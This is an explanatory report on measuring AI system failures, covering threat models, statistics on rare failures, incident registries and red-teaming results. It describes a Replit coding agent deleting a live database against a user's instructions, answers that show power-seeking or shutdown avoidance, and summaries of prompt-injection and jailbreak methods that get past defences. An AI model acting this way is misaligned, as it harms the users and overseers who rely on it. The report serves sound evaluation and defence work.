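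Security engineers also use catalogues of known attacks. ATLAS, from the American non-profit organisation MITRE, covers attacks on AI systems. A team looks up the techniques that could apply to its system and gets a list of attacks and countermeasures to consider. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an assessment by the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends ATLAS because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or treat them as a formality. According to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version contained 66 techniques, 26 countermeasures and 33 case studies, and labelled each technique by how strong the evidence for it was. MITRE (2026) has since expanded the catalogue and developed code for staging some of the attacks, beginning with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

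*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published in March by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under this classification, the competitor's email is an "indirect prompt injection" against a generative system already in use. The attacker's goal is to compromise privacy, and the capability is "resource control", meaning control over material that the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many such attacks to the design weakness that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The classification excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary, so a developer who relied on it alone would not list the error involving the wrong Chris.

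### Describing the attacker and the operating conditions

A list of attacks doesn't settle how strong an attacker the system has to withstand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, argue that a claim about an attack means something only under an explicit threat model. Their survey covers world models, which are AI models that predict what would happen if a robot or other system took a given action. But the items they want in a description of an attacker apply just as well to the office assistant:

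- **Goal:** to obtain the contract.
- **Access:** the competitor can email the user while the assistant is in use, but had no influence on its training and can't see the user's requests.
- **Knowledge:** the competitor knows which product the company uses and has a copy to practise on, but doesn't know the company's settings.
- **Budget:** 500 emails in a month.
- **Persistence:** if the assistant saves notes about past emails, a hidden instruction could stay in its memory for weeks.
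- **Ability to adapt:** the competitor can reword the instruction after each failure.

Any of these can change the verdict on a safety measure. The budget matters, for example, because if the competitor can send enough emails, even blind guesses will probably succeed eventually.

The assumption about what the attacker knows is often the hardest to choose. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and works through the ordinary interface. Grey-box attacks, like the competitor's, fall in between. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, but say that the main reason for studying white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. A developer who assumes that the competitor knows nothing is relying on the competitor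 not to learn how the system works.

For accidents, Wang and colleagues want a parallel description of the operating conditions "without inventing an attacker". It includes the data used for training and testing, how much the surroundings vary, what disturbances occur, what the system can observe, which version is running, whether anyone can reset it after a mistake, and how severe the consequences would be. For the office assistant, the description might read:

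- **Range of inputs:** up to 300 emails a day in English or French, in threads of up to 200 messages.
- **Disturbances:** server failures, duplicate emails, unreadable attachments and an out-of-date address book.
- **User errors:** vague requests, first names without surnames, and approval of messages without reading them.
- **Severity:** anything from embarrassment to the loss of a major contract, with no way to recall a message once it has left the company.

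Wang and colleagues' list leaves out the user errors, which matter a great deal for an office assistant. Khlaaf's approach can include them. It borrows the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly, and extends it to cover the people who use the system and those it affects. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city in the rain. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general, and concludes that a general-purpose AI model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

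Rare inputs still count as accidents if nobody arranged them. An email in Portuguese falls outside the description above, but it is an attack only if somebody chose Portuguese to get past a filter.

Wang and colleagues accept that one measure may protect against both accidents and attacks, but they say results from random corruption are not evidence that it protects against an adaptive adversary. If the developer tests the assistant on 10,000 emails with random typos and missing lines, a good result supports a claim about the operating conditions but not about the competitor. A test with one fixed set of hidden instructions isn't enough either, because the competitor can reword them. This rule for interpreting evidence follows from the gap between average and worst-case performance, though Wang and colleagues didn't test it in an experiment.

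### From an accident to an enforceable rule

The closest published case to the office assistant is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how this agent could leak private information without an attacker. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the appointment.

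Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to prevent this. They list the people affected, what each values, and the losses that would follow if the agent failed to respect those values. The user values privacy and could lose it, and colleagues value prompt notice and could miss a change. They then look for behaviour that could cause each loss and write requirements to prevent it. The agent must leave private information out of emails about a change unless the user authorises sharing it, and must promptly notify everyone attending.

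A language model may interpret such requirements loosely, so Doshi and colleagues turn them into rules for a separate program to enforce. Every piece of data carries a confidentiality label, and the program checks each command before it takes effect. It blocks emails that contain anything the recipient shouldn't see, requires one email to each attendee after every change, and asks the user in uncertain cases. Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model of the system, using software that examines every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result depends on correct labels, and they had not yet built the program for real agents.

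The privacy rule applies whatever the reason for the leak, so it also stops a hidden instruction from sending private events to a stranger. But if the agent can also add people to a meeting, a hidden instruction could first invite the attacker, who would then count as an attendee and could receive the details. Someone drawing trust boundaries would immediately ask who controls the list of attendees, which someone looking only for accidents has little reason to do. Doshi and colleagues' labels also record whether data comes from a trusted source, so a developer who thought of this attack could add a rule against it.

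### Is a threat one kind of hazard?

Khlaaf argues that security analysis should be part of a wider safety assessment. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm to people, property or the environment. A threat is an event that could compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Because such an event can lead to harm, Khlaaf treats a threat as a type of hazard. Security engineers would still do threat modelling but would feed the results into the safety assessment.

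Khlaaf's main reason is that threat modelling protects a system from its surroundings, so it is poor at finding harm the system does to others. For example, the office assistant might write curter replies to people with foreign names. Nobody has attacked the assistant, and the problem fits none of STRIDE's six categories, so a developer who did only a security analysis could easily miss it. Khlaaf also criticises the scoring schemes that security engineers use to rank threats, because the scores are subjective and measure individual weaknesses instead of the design as a whole.

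The argument is convincing about which hazards belong on the list, but less so about how to rank them. Khlaaf multiplies the probability of each hazard by its severity. The developer can estimate how often the assistant will choose the wrong Chris by counting mistakes in a trial. But the chance of an attack depends on whether a competitor wants the contract and on what the competitor learns about the defences. Brown and Cox raised this objection to estimating the odds of terrorist attacks. Khlaaf acknowledges that estimating the probability of AI failures is an unsolved problem, and it is harder still when there is an attacker.

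Wang and colleagues use one map of the system for accidents and attacks but analyse the two separately, each with its own assumptions about causes, because the defences need different tests. For accidents, developers have to check that tests cover the expected conditions, that the system's confidence matches its accuracy, and that it fails gracefully. For attacks, they have to consider an adversary who knows the defence, hides the attempt and adapts.

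*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar view from research on robots. A robot may fail to detect an obstacle because of an ordinary perception error or because someone put a specially designed patch on it, and the collision is the same in both cases. The paper therefore recommends separately recording the adversary, the first trust boundary the attack crossed, the security objective and the physical consequence. An engineer who records only the collision can't tell whether to improve the robot's vision in general or to protect it against patches.

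Khlaaf's proposal is compatible with this. A developer could keep a single list of hazards, note whether each one requires an attacker, and estimate probabilities only for the accidents. For attacks, the developer would specify the strongest attacker the system has to withstand.

### Combined methods

Engineers have developed several methods for analysing accidents and attacks together. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) sorts them into two groups. Some extend component-based safety techniques. FMVEA, for example, adds vulnerabilities to FMEA's list of failures. Others start from the whole system and focus on how its parts interact.

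STPA suits this because it defines hazards in terms of worst-case surroundings, so nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is. William Young and Nancy Leveson's security version, STPA-Sec, has similar steps and focuses on controlling weaknesses in the system instead of trying to avoid each threat. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) explains that controlling one weakness may reduce several threats. For example, if text from outsiders can never determine who receives a message, the developer doesn't have to predict every wording an attacker might try.

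STPA-Sec can miss security problems that don't affect safety. A later method, STPA-SafeSec, adds security constraints to cover these problems. It also links the abstract control diagram to the system's real components, so the analyst can see which computer or connection an attacker would need to reach.

Even ordinary STPA can identify attacks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes an STPA of AI tools that help engineers with safety analysis. The STPA identified accidents, such as a tool emailing a report that still contained unresolved errors, and an attack in which someone tampers with a system's description to steer the safety analysis. But the four questions about unsafe commands don't cover the attacker's knowledge or budget, so a developer would still have to specify these before testing a defence.

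A joint analysis can also reveal conflicting requirements. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a method that combines STPA with a NIST guide to security risks and automatically checks pairs of safety and security constraints for conflicts. For example, the office assistant's developer might require it to acknowledge every urgent email within five minutes, to prevent accidents, and to get the user's approval before replying to a stranger, to prevent attacks. If a new customer reports an emergency while the user is on a plane, the assistant can't meet both requirements.

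## How are failures without an attacker measured?

A developer who has described the conditions in which an office assistant will work can test it on a sample of requests like those users will send and count the failures. If 30 of 10,000 test messages go to the wrong person, about three in every 1,000 will probably do so in use. The most serious failures are rarer than that, and a test of reasonable size often finds none. The developer then has to work out how strongly that result suggests the assistant is safe.

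### What a clean test rules out

If an assistant handles n independent requests without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. To derive it, suppose the assistant fails with probability p on each request. The chance of no failures in n requests is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would make this chance less than 5%, so the largest value they can't reject satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

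| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But after 3,000 trials without a failure, the developer can't rule out 1,000 failures a day. A single failure in those trials would have raised the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

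The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If 30 employees supply 100 requests each, and the assistant fails only for people with a certain kind of address book, the developer has in effect tested 30 address books, and the bound is about 10%. The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the results notices every failure. If they miss half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

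The most important assumption is that the test requests come from the same mix as the requests in use. This can fail by accident. Suppose 1% of the emails used to test an email assistant are in French, and the assistant mishandles 5% of those but makes no other mistakes. Its failure rate is 0.05%, so it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. If the company then opens a Paris office and half the mail is in French, the failure rate rises to 2.5%.

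An attacker breaks the same assumption on purpose by choosing the inputs. Even three million trials without a failure only put an upper bound on how often failing inputs appear in ordinary mail, and can't show that none exist. So developers test against attackers separately, by having people or programs search for failures.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Three million trials may cost too much, particularly if a person has to check each result. Counting each trial only as a pass or a fail also wastes information. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a question that gets a safe answer 99 times may get a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures that a test has not yet produced.

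Jones and colleagues estimate, for each test query, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, which they call the elicitation probability. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. They found that the highest probabilities in a set of queries rise in a regular way as the set grows, so a developer can measure the trend on a small sample and extend it to a larger one.

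In an invented sample of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and the worst query has a probability of 10⁻². Going from 100 queries to 1,000 therefore halves the exponent, from −4 to −2. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of 10⁻¹, or 10%, and the worst of 100,000 will have a probability of 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 32%. Yet a developer who took one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would very probably see nothing wrong.

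Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a straight line among the highest scores for many kinds of data.

In one experiment without an attacker, researchers had a model write 100,000 sets of instructions for AI assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the same model multiple-choice questions under each set. Some answers, counted as bad, involved seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 sets of instructions to predict the highest probability of a bad answer among 10,000 to 90,000 sets. Their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for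 a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The advantage was smaller on the questions that mattered most, where no bad answer had reached a probability of 50% in the sample. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it has real work and tools.

They also tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, assuming that the people asking didn't adapt to the model's replies. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while forecasts using the bell curve were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they reassure a developer who should be worried.

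*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the risk from untested queries. It calculates the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above some threshold, based on the share of test queries above that threshold. The formula is the same as for at least one failure in n tries. The researchers tried this on 309 questions, each paraphrased 25 ways, using 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to forecast the risk in the rest.

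Both methods get more out of a small sample, but both still rely on the assumption about the mix of queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adjust their queries to the model and say they did not study such shifts. They also fit their line to only ten points, so a different sample could give a noticeably different forecast. They checked their forecasts on at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, while a popular service may receive billions.

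### Asking again and asking differently

A test that asks each question only once can also hide unreliability in ordinary tasks. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

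The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and given several tries they could solve at least one question in every family of questions. But their average fell to 86% when Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants, so the models evidently had the ability but didn't always use it.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, since requiring several right answers lowers any score below 100%. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and 20 in a row 54% of the time. The stricter score is still fair, because an office assistant may well need 20 correct steps to finish a job, and a user who has watched it succeed once will expect it to succeed again.

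Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. A developer whose assistant reads scanned invoices therefore faces a greater risk of accidental failure than one whose assistant reads only typed email.

Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured questions where a failure would look absurd. The 86% therefore doesn't estimate how often models succeed in everyday use. To estimate an everyday failure rate, a developer would have to draw requests at random from real use, then repeat and reword each of them in the same way.

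### Failures per mile

Once a system is in use, its operator can count real failures. The count means little without the exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. For cars, exposure is usually measured in miles driven.

The driverless taxi company Waymo publishes its crash rate alongside a rate for human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had about 180 injury crashes, or 0.67 per million miles. Human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over that distance, or 3.77 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 82% lower overall, with reductions ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

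The human crash rate comes from police reports. Because people don't report every crash, Waymo adjusted the rate using a government estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be roughly 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because some streets are more dangerous than others.

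Even a count of zero failures is informative when we know the exposure, such as the miles driven. Waymo's cars had no crashes causing serious injury or death over 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles. By the rule of three (3 divided by the exposure), the true rate there is probably below 0.045 per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In the Atlanta area they also had none, but over only 8.6 million miles. The upper bound there is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the Atlanta record alone doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

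*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, supports the general result. It reports 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, based on about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. The researchers first removed duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report. They judged that 89 of the remaining crashes involved Waymo's cars and 50 involved those of a competitor, Cruise. These counts don't show that Cruise was safer, because it published no mileage and IIHS could not calculate its crash rate.

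Even good exposure data describe the past. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warning that the cars and their software keep changing, so many of the miles belong to versions that no longer exist. The rate also depends on where the cars drove and which events count. The comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after three had entered a stretch closed for construction and another had tried to drive around police cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua reports that Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not have appeared in the injury-crash rate even if it had covered freeways.

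### A registry of agent failures

Public reports of failures by AI agents rarely include a measure of how much the agents were used, but they can still show what kinds of failure happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Each event needed a source that the researchers could retrieve and an exact quotation supporting it. They excluded another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement.

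The researchers coded several things about each event, three of which matter most here:

- Whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence. If so, the harm was "realized". If someone only showed that it could happen, even on a live product, it was "demonstrated".
- How the event came to light. The four classes are an attack or attempt seen in the wild, a safety failure that no adversary triggered, a responsible disclosure of a weakness in a product, and a demonstration by researchers.
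- What part the AI played. In 380 records the agent itself acted, in 69 it was the target, and in 36 a person acted on its output. In the other two, someone merely elicited a response.

One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second checked all 487 records. The second person could see the existing labels, so nobody knows how often two people working independently would have agreed. The results for the four classes differ enormously:

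| How the event came to light | Records | Records with realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Safety failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |

People usually hear about an accident because it did damage, and an agent that nearly deletes a file seldom makes the news. Security researchers try to report a weakness before anyone exploits it, so a responsible disclosure should involve no victims. Because of these differences in reporting, accidents aren't necessarily 95 times as harmful as weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Of the 110 records of attacks in the wild, 92 involve harm.

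Some of the accidents in the registry involve physical machines that do not use generative AI, and 43 of the 44 records about such machines involve actual harm. Among generative systems in which the agent itself acted, the registry lists 38 accidents, 34 of them harmful, and 56 attacks in the wild, 44 of them harmful. These numbers are small, but they are enough to justify testing for both accidents and attacks.

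### Replit and EchoLeak

Two events from the summer of 2025 show why Kumar and colleagues distinguish harm from demonstration. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent caused real data loss without anyone tricking it, even though the user had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

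The other event, EchoLeak, was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. In June, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Copilot send out private data. The user didn't have to click on anything, but Copilot retrieved the email only when the user asked for something else. Kumar and colleagues found no documented harm to any customer and recorded EchoLeak as demonstrated, although a paper on the attack calls it a "real-world" exploit.

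The Replit case shows that an agent can do this kind of damage in ordinary use, but not how often. A developer could estimate how often by running an agent on many routine coding jobs during a code freeze, varying the tasks and permissions, and counting the forbidden changes. EchoLeak showed that an attack on Copilot was possible, but running Copilot on thousands of ordinary emails would be a poor way to find another, because ordinary correspondents don't write emails designed to exploit it.

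### What attack-only tests leave out

Some well-known tests of agents cover only attacks. InjecAgent pairs each of 17 tools that a user might call with each of 62 attacks, for 1,054 test cases. In every case, a tool returns text that contains an attacker's instruction. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with their registry and found that none resembled the 92 failures without an attacker. The cases also cover only three of the registry's 12 types of system, namely office assistants, browser agents and coding agents.

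InjecAgent is designed to test prompt injection, so a developer would be wrong to treat a good score on it as evidence that an agent won't delete a database by itself. To cover such accidents, Kumar and colleagues recommend varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery, without any hostile text. For example, a tester might give a coding agent a routine job, full access to the database and a backup that turns out to be empty.

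### Why the registry can't give a failure rate

The registry lists 92 accidents, but nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out over the same period, so the failure rate could be very low or alarmingly high. Each record also counts once, whether it concerns one victim or thousands.

The counts depend heavily on who publishes. The security blog Embrace the Red alone supplied 75 of the 336 records about generative agents that acted, and none of those 75 involved realized harm. Leaving them out raises the share of harmful records from 24% to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents, compared with 8% for assistants. This gap may be evidence that autonomy is dangerous, but it also reflects what gets published, since most of the records about assistants are responsible disclosures, which almost never involve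 harm.

The registry also lacks cases where a safety measure worked. If a permission check stops an agent from deleting a database, the operator has little reason to tell anyone. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't describe how any safety measure performed, so the registry can't show which measures prevent accidents. The researchers searched in English, so they probably missed events reported only in other languages.

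Kumar and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. Their employer, the software company Anaconda, sells security products for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in how serious agent failures appear. They planned a way for people to correct records independently of the company, but it wasn't operating when they closed the collection. Outsiders can still use the links and quotations to check individual records. A company that runs agents could supply the missing denominator from its own logs by publishing the number of tasks alongside the number of failures, as Waymo does with miles and crashes.

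## What does red teaming measure?

Developers learn little about attackers by counting failures in ordinary use, so they also use red teaming, in which people or programs act as users or attackers and look for failures before others find them. For the office assistant, one tester might play a hurried manager who knows two people called Chris and writes vague requests. Another might play the competitor and spend a week rewording a hidden instruction until the assistant sends the contract. Developers call both red teaming, but if the first tester finds nothing, that is no evidence about whether the competitor would succeed.

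### Probing for harm and simulating an attacker

In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described an early large exercise of this kind. They paid crowdworkers to talk to language models and try to get harmful output from them, and published nearly 39,000 of the attempts. The researchers learned which kinds of harm came up and gained material for making models less harmful. In 2025 Microsoft's red team reviewed its tests of 100 AI products and described each test partly by the person the tester was playing, such as a scammer or an ordinary chatbot user who meant no harm.

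Khlaaf objects to the name "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. People who "red-team" a language model usually probe it for harmful outputs and update the model later. Khlaaf would call this boundary testing or stress testing, which means trying unusual inputs to find unknown ways of failing. This is useful safety work, but a customer who reads that a company red-teamed its model may assume the model has withstood a serious attack.

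Khlaaf wrote that in 2023, and some testing has since moved closer to the older meaning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a red team that poses as attackers and tries to extract dangerous information from new models. But such tests mostly measure whether the model reveals the information, and much less often whether the company notices the attempt and closes the account. When OpenAI opened its systems to AISI's testers, it switched off some of its safeguards and enforcement so they could examine individual parts. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't test the company's response to a real attack.

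### From fixed lists to open contests

Attack tests differ greatly in strength. From weakest to strongest, they run roughly as follows:

1. Testers send a fixed list of attacks that somebody wrote earlier, perhaps for a different model.
2. A program combines known techniques at random, which produces attacks that the developer hasn't seen in exactly that form.
3. A program searches for an attack, using the system's responses to revise each attempt.
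4. Experts study the system and devise attacks for it, usually with programs to help them.
5. Anyone can enter an open contest, with prizes for those who succeed.

The order isn't strict, since a good program can beat a mediocre expert. But the first two kinds of test use static attacks, while the last three normally involve adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence.

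A fixed list of attacks takes little effort to run and lets a developer repeat the same test on the next model, but the choice of attacks affects the comparison. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks that other models had written to get past earlier GPT models. The company acknowledges that those earlier models were bound to do badly on it. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training Astra, to check that Astra had learned to resist more than one attacker's methods. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The improvement may well be real, but neither figure predicts how often somebody with a new method would succeed.

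Scores also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. In OpenAI's adaptive tests, the attacker gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, used a similar measure for prompt injection, with 1,810 attacks from its contests. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every scenario were equally vulnerable, those figures would correspond to success rates of about 0.6% and 2% per attempt.

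In a separate internal test, Astra resisted prompt injections 99.79% of the time, averaged over queries. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how much static attacks miss. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

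Their most informative comparison used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which an assistant reads material that an attacker may have altered. The researchers first tried AgentDojo's standard, fixed attack. They then ran a search program that could query the system up to 800 times for each of 80 scenarios, revising its attempts as it went. A scenario counted as broken if any attempt worked. The table gives the results for two models, alone and with five of the defences. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. PromptGuard and PIGuard are filters that flag suspicious text. MELON runs the assistant a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions.

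| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Typical queries needed (median) | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 0% | 71% |

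The standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who added any of these defences and ran only that test would have recorded a perfect score, even though the defence contributed nothing to it. The search broke the same undefended model in three of the four scenarios.

Some defences helped a little. PIGuard more than tripled the typical number of queries the search needed against Gemini, and Spotlighting cut the search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With Gemini, however, Spotlighting added only one query to the attack. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would also produce a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

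The search also succeeded more often when it included information about the defence. It succeeded against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, 76% of the time without information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with a full description.

These numbers can't be used to rank the 12 defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested several of them on different tasks and picked whichever attack they expected to work best. They also left out designs in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. Hidden instructions would have been certain to fail against those designs in most of the scenarios, though such assistants can do fewer kinds of work. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on warnings, extra training or filters to stop a persistent attacker, but not evidence that every defence fails.

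### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. The top scorer won $8,000, and the person with the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. Nobody told the participants which defences they might face.

The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded on each scenario, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had a single run. Three individuals attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

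The contest also shows that an attack success rate can be very misleading when it isn't clear what it is a share of. In one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submitted attacks succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. That share depends heavily on who takes part, so the difference doesn't show that the filter helped the attackers. A few beginners who keep sending the same ineffective message can make a vulnerable system look secure. The number of scenarios that at least one person broke is a better measure for a developer who wants to know whether a defence can be broken.

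### The price of a jailbreak

Random combinations of known techniques are a weaker test than a search or a contest, but they make it easier to compare models because every model faces the same attacks. FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, ran such a test in June and July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

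The testers used 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They called a jailbreak universal if it got substantial help with at least 75% of the requests in one domain, or 54 out of 72. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per domain. Only those that worked on at least half went on to a second set of 24, and those that passed that round went on to all 72.

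| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

For Grok, about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, compared with more than three-quarters of the expert's. The expert did best in the domains where random attacks also did well. Random testing therefore seems useful for finding the domains where a model is weak, but not for estimating how weak it is.

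FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok in the cyber domain alone at $24. The leaderboard's estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they measure relative difficulty, not market prices. They also don't measure how much damage an answer could do. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct.

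FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the results. A model meets it if none of these widely available techniques, alone or in easily found combinations, can reliably get the model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that fails is open to attacks that other companies already block. Passing is weaker evidence, because attacks outside the test may still succeed. Timm and colleagues left out every attack that adapts to the model's answers, because running a separate search for each of so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, so the attacks they left out are the ones most likely to change the zeros in the table.

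### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures how hard a system's safeguards are to break by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Finding a jailbreak for the first system took ten minutes, because the testers could use a weakness that was already public. The second system required a new attack, which took more than seven hours. By the time the report was published, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

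The time a jailbreak takes varies with the subject as well as the system. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025), who leads the red team, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies had concentrated their defences on biology. Reporting a single time for the whole model would hide the difference between subjects.

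Jailbreaking more recent models still takes hours rather than weeks. In spring 2026, AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. The drop from seven hours in the earlier test to six doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because the earlier test concerned biology and this one concerned hacking.

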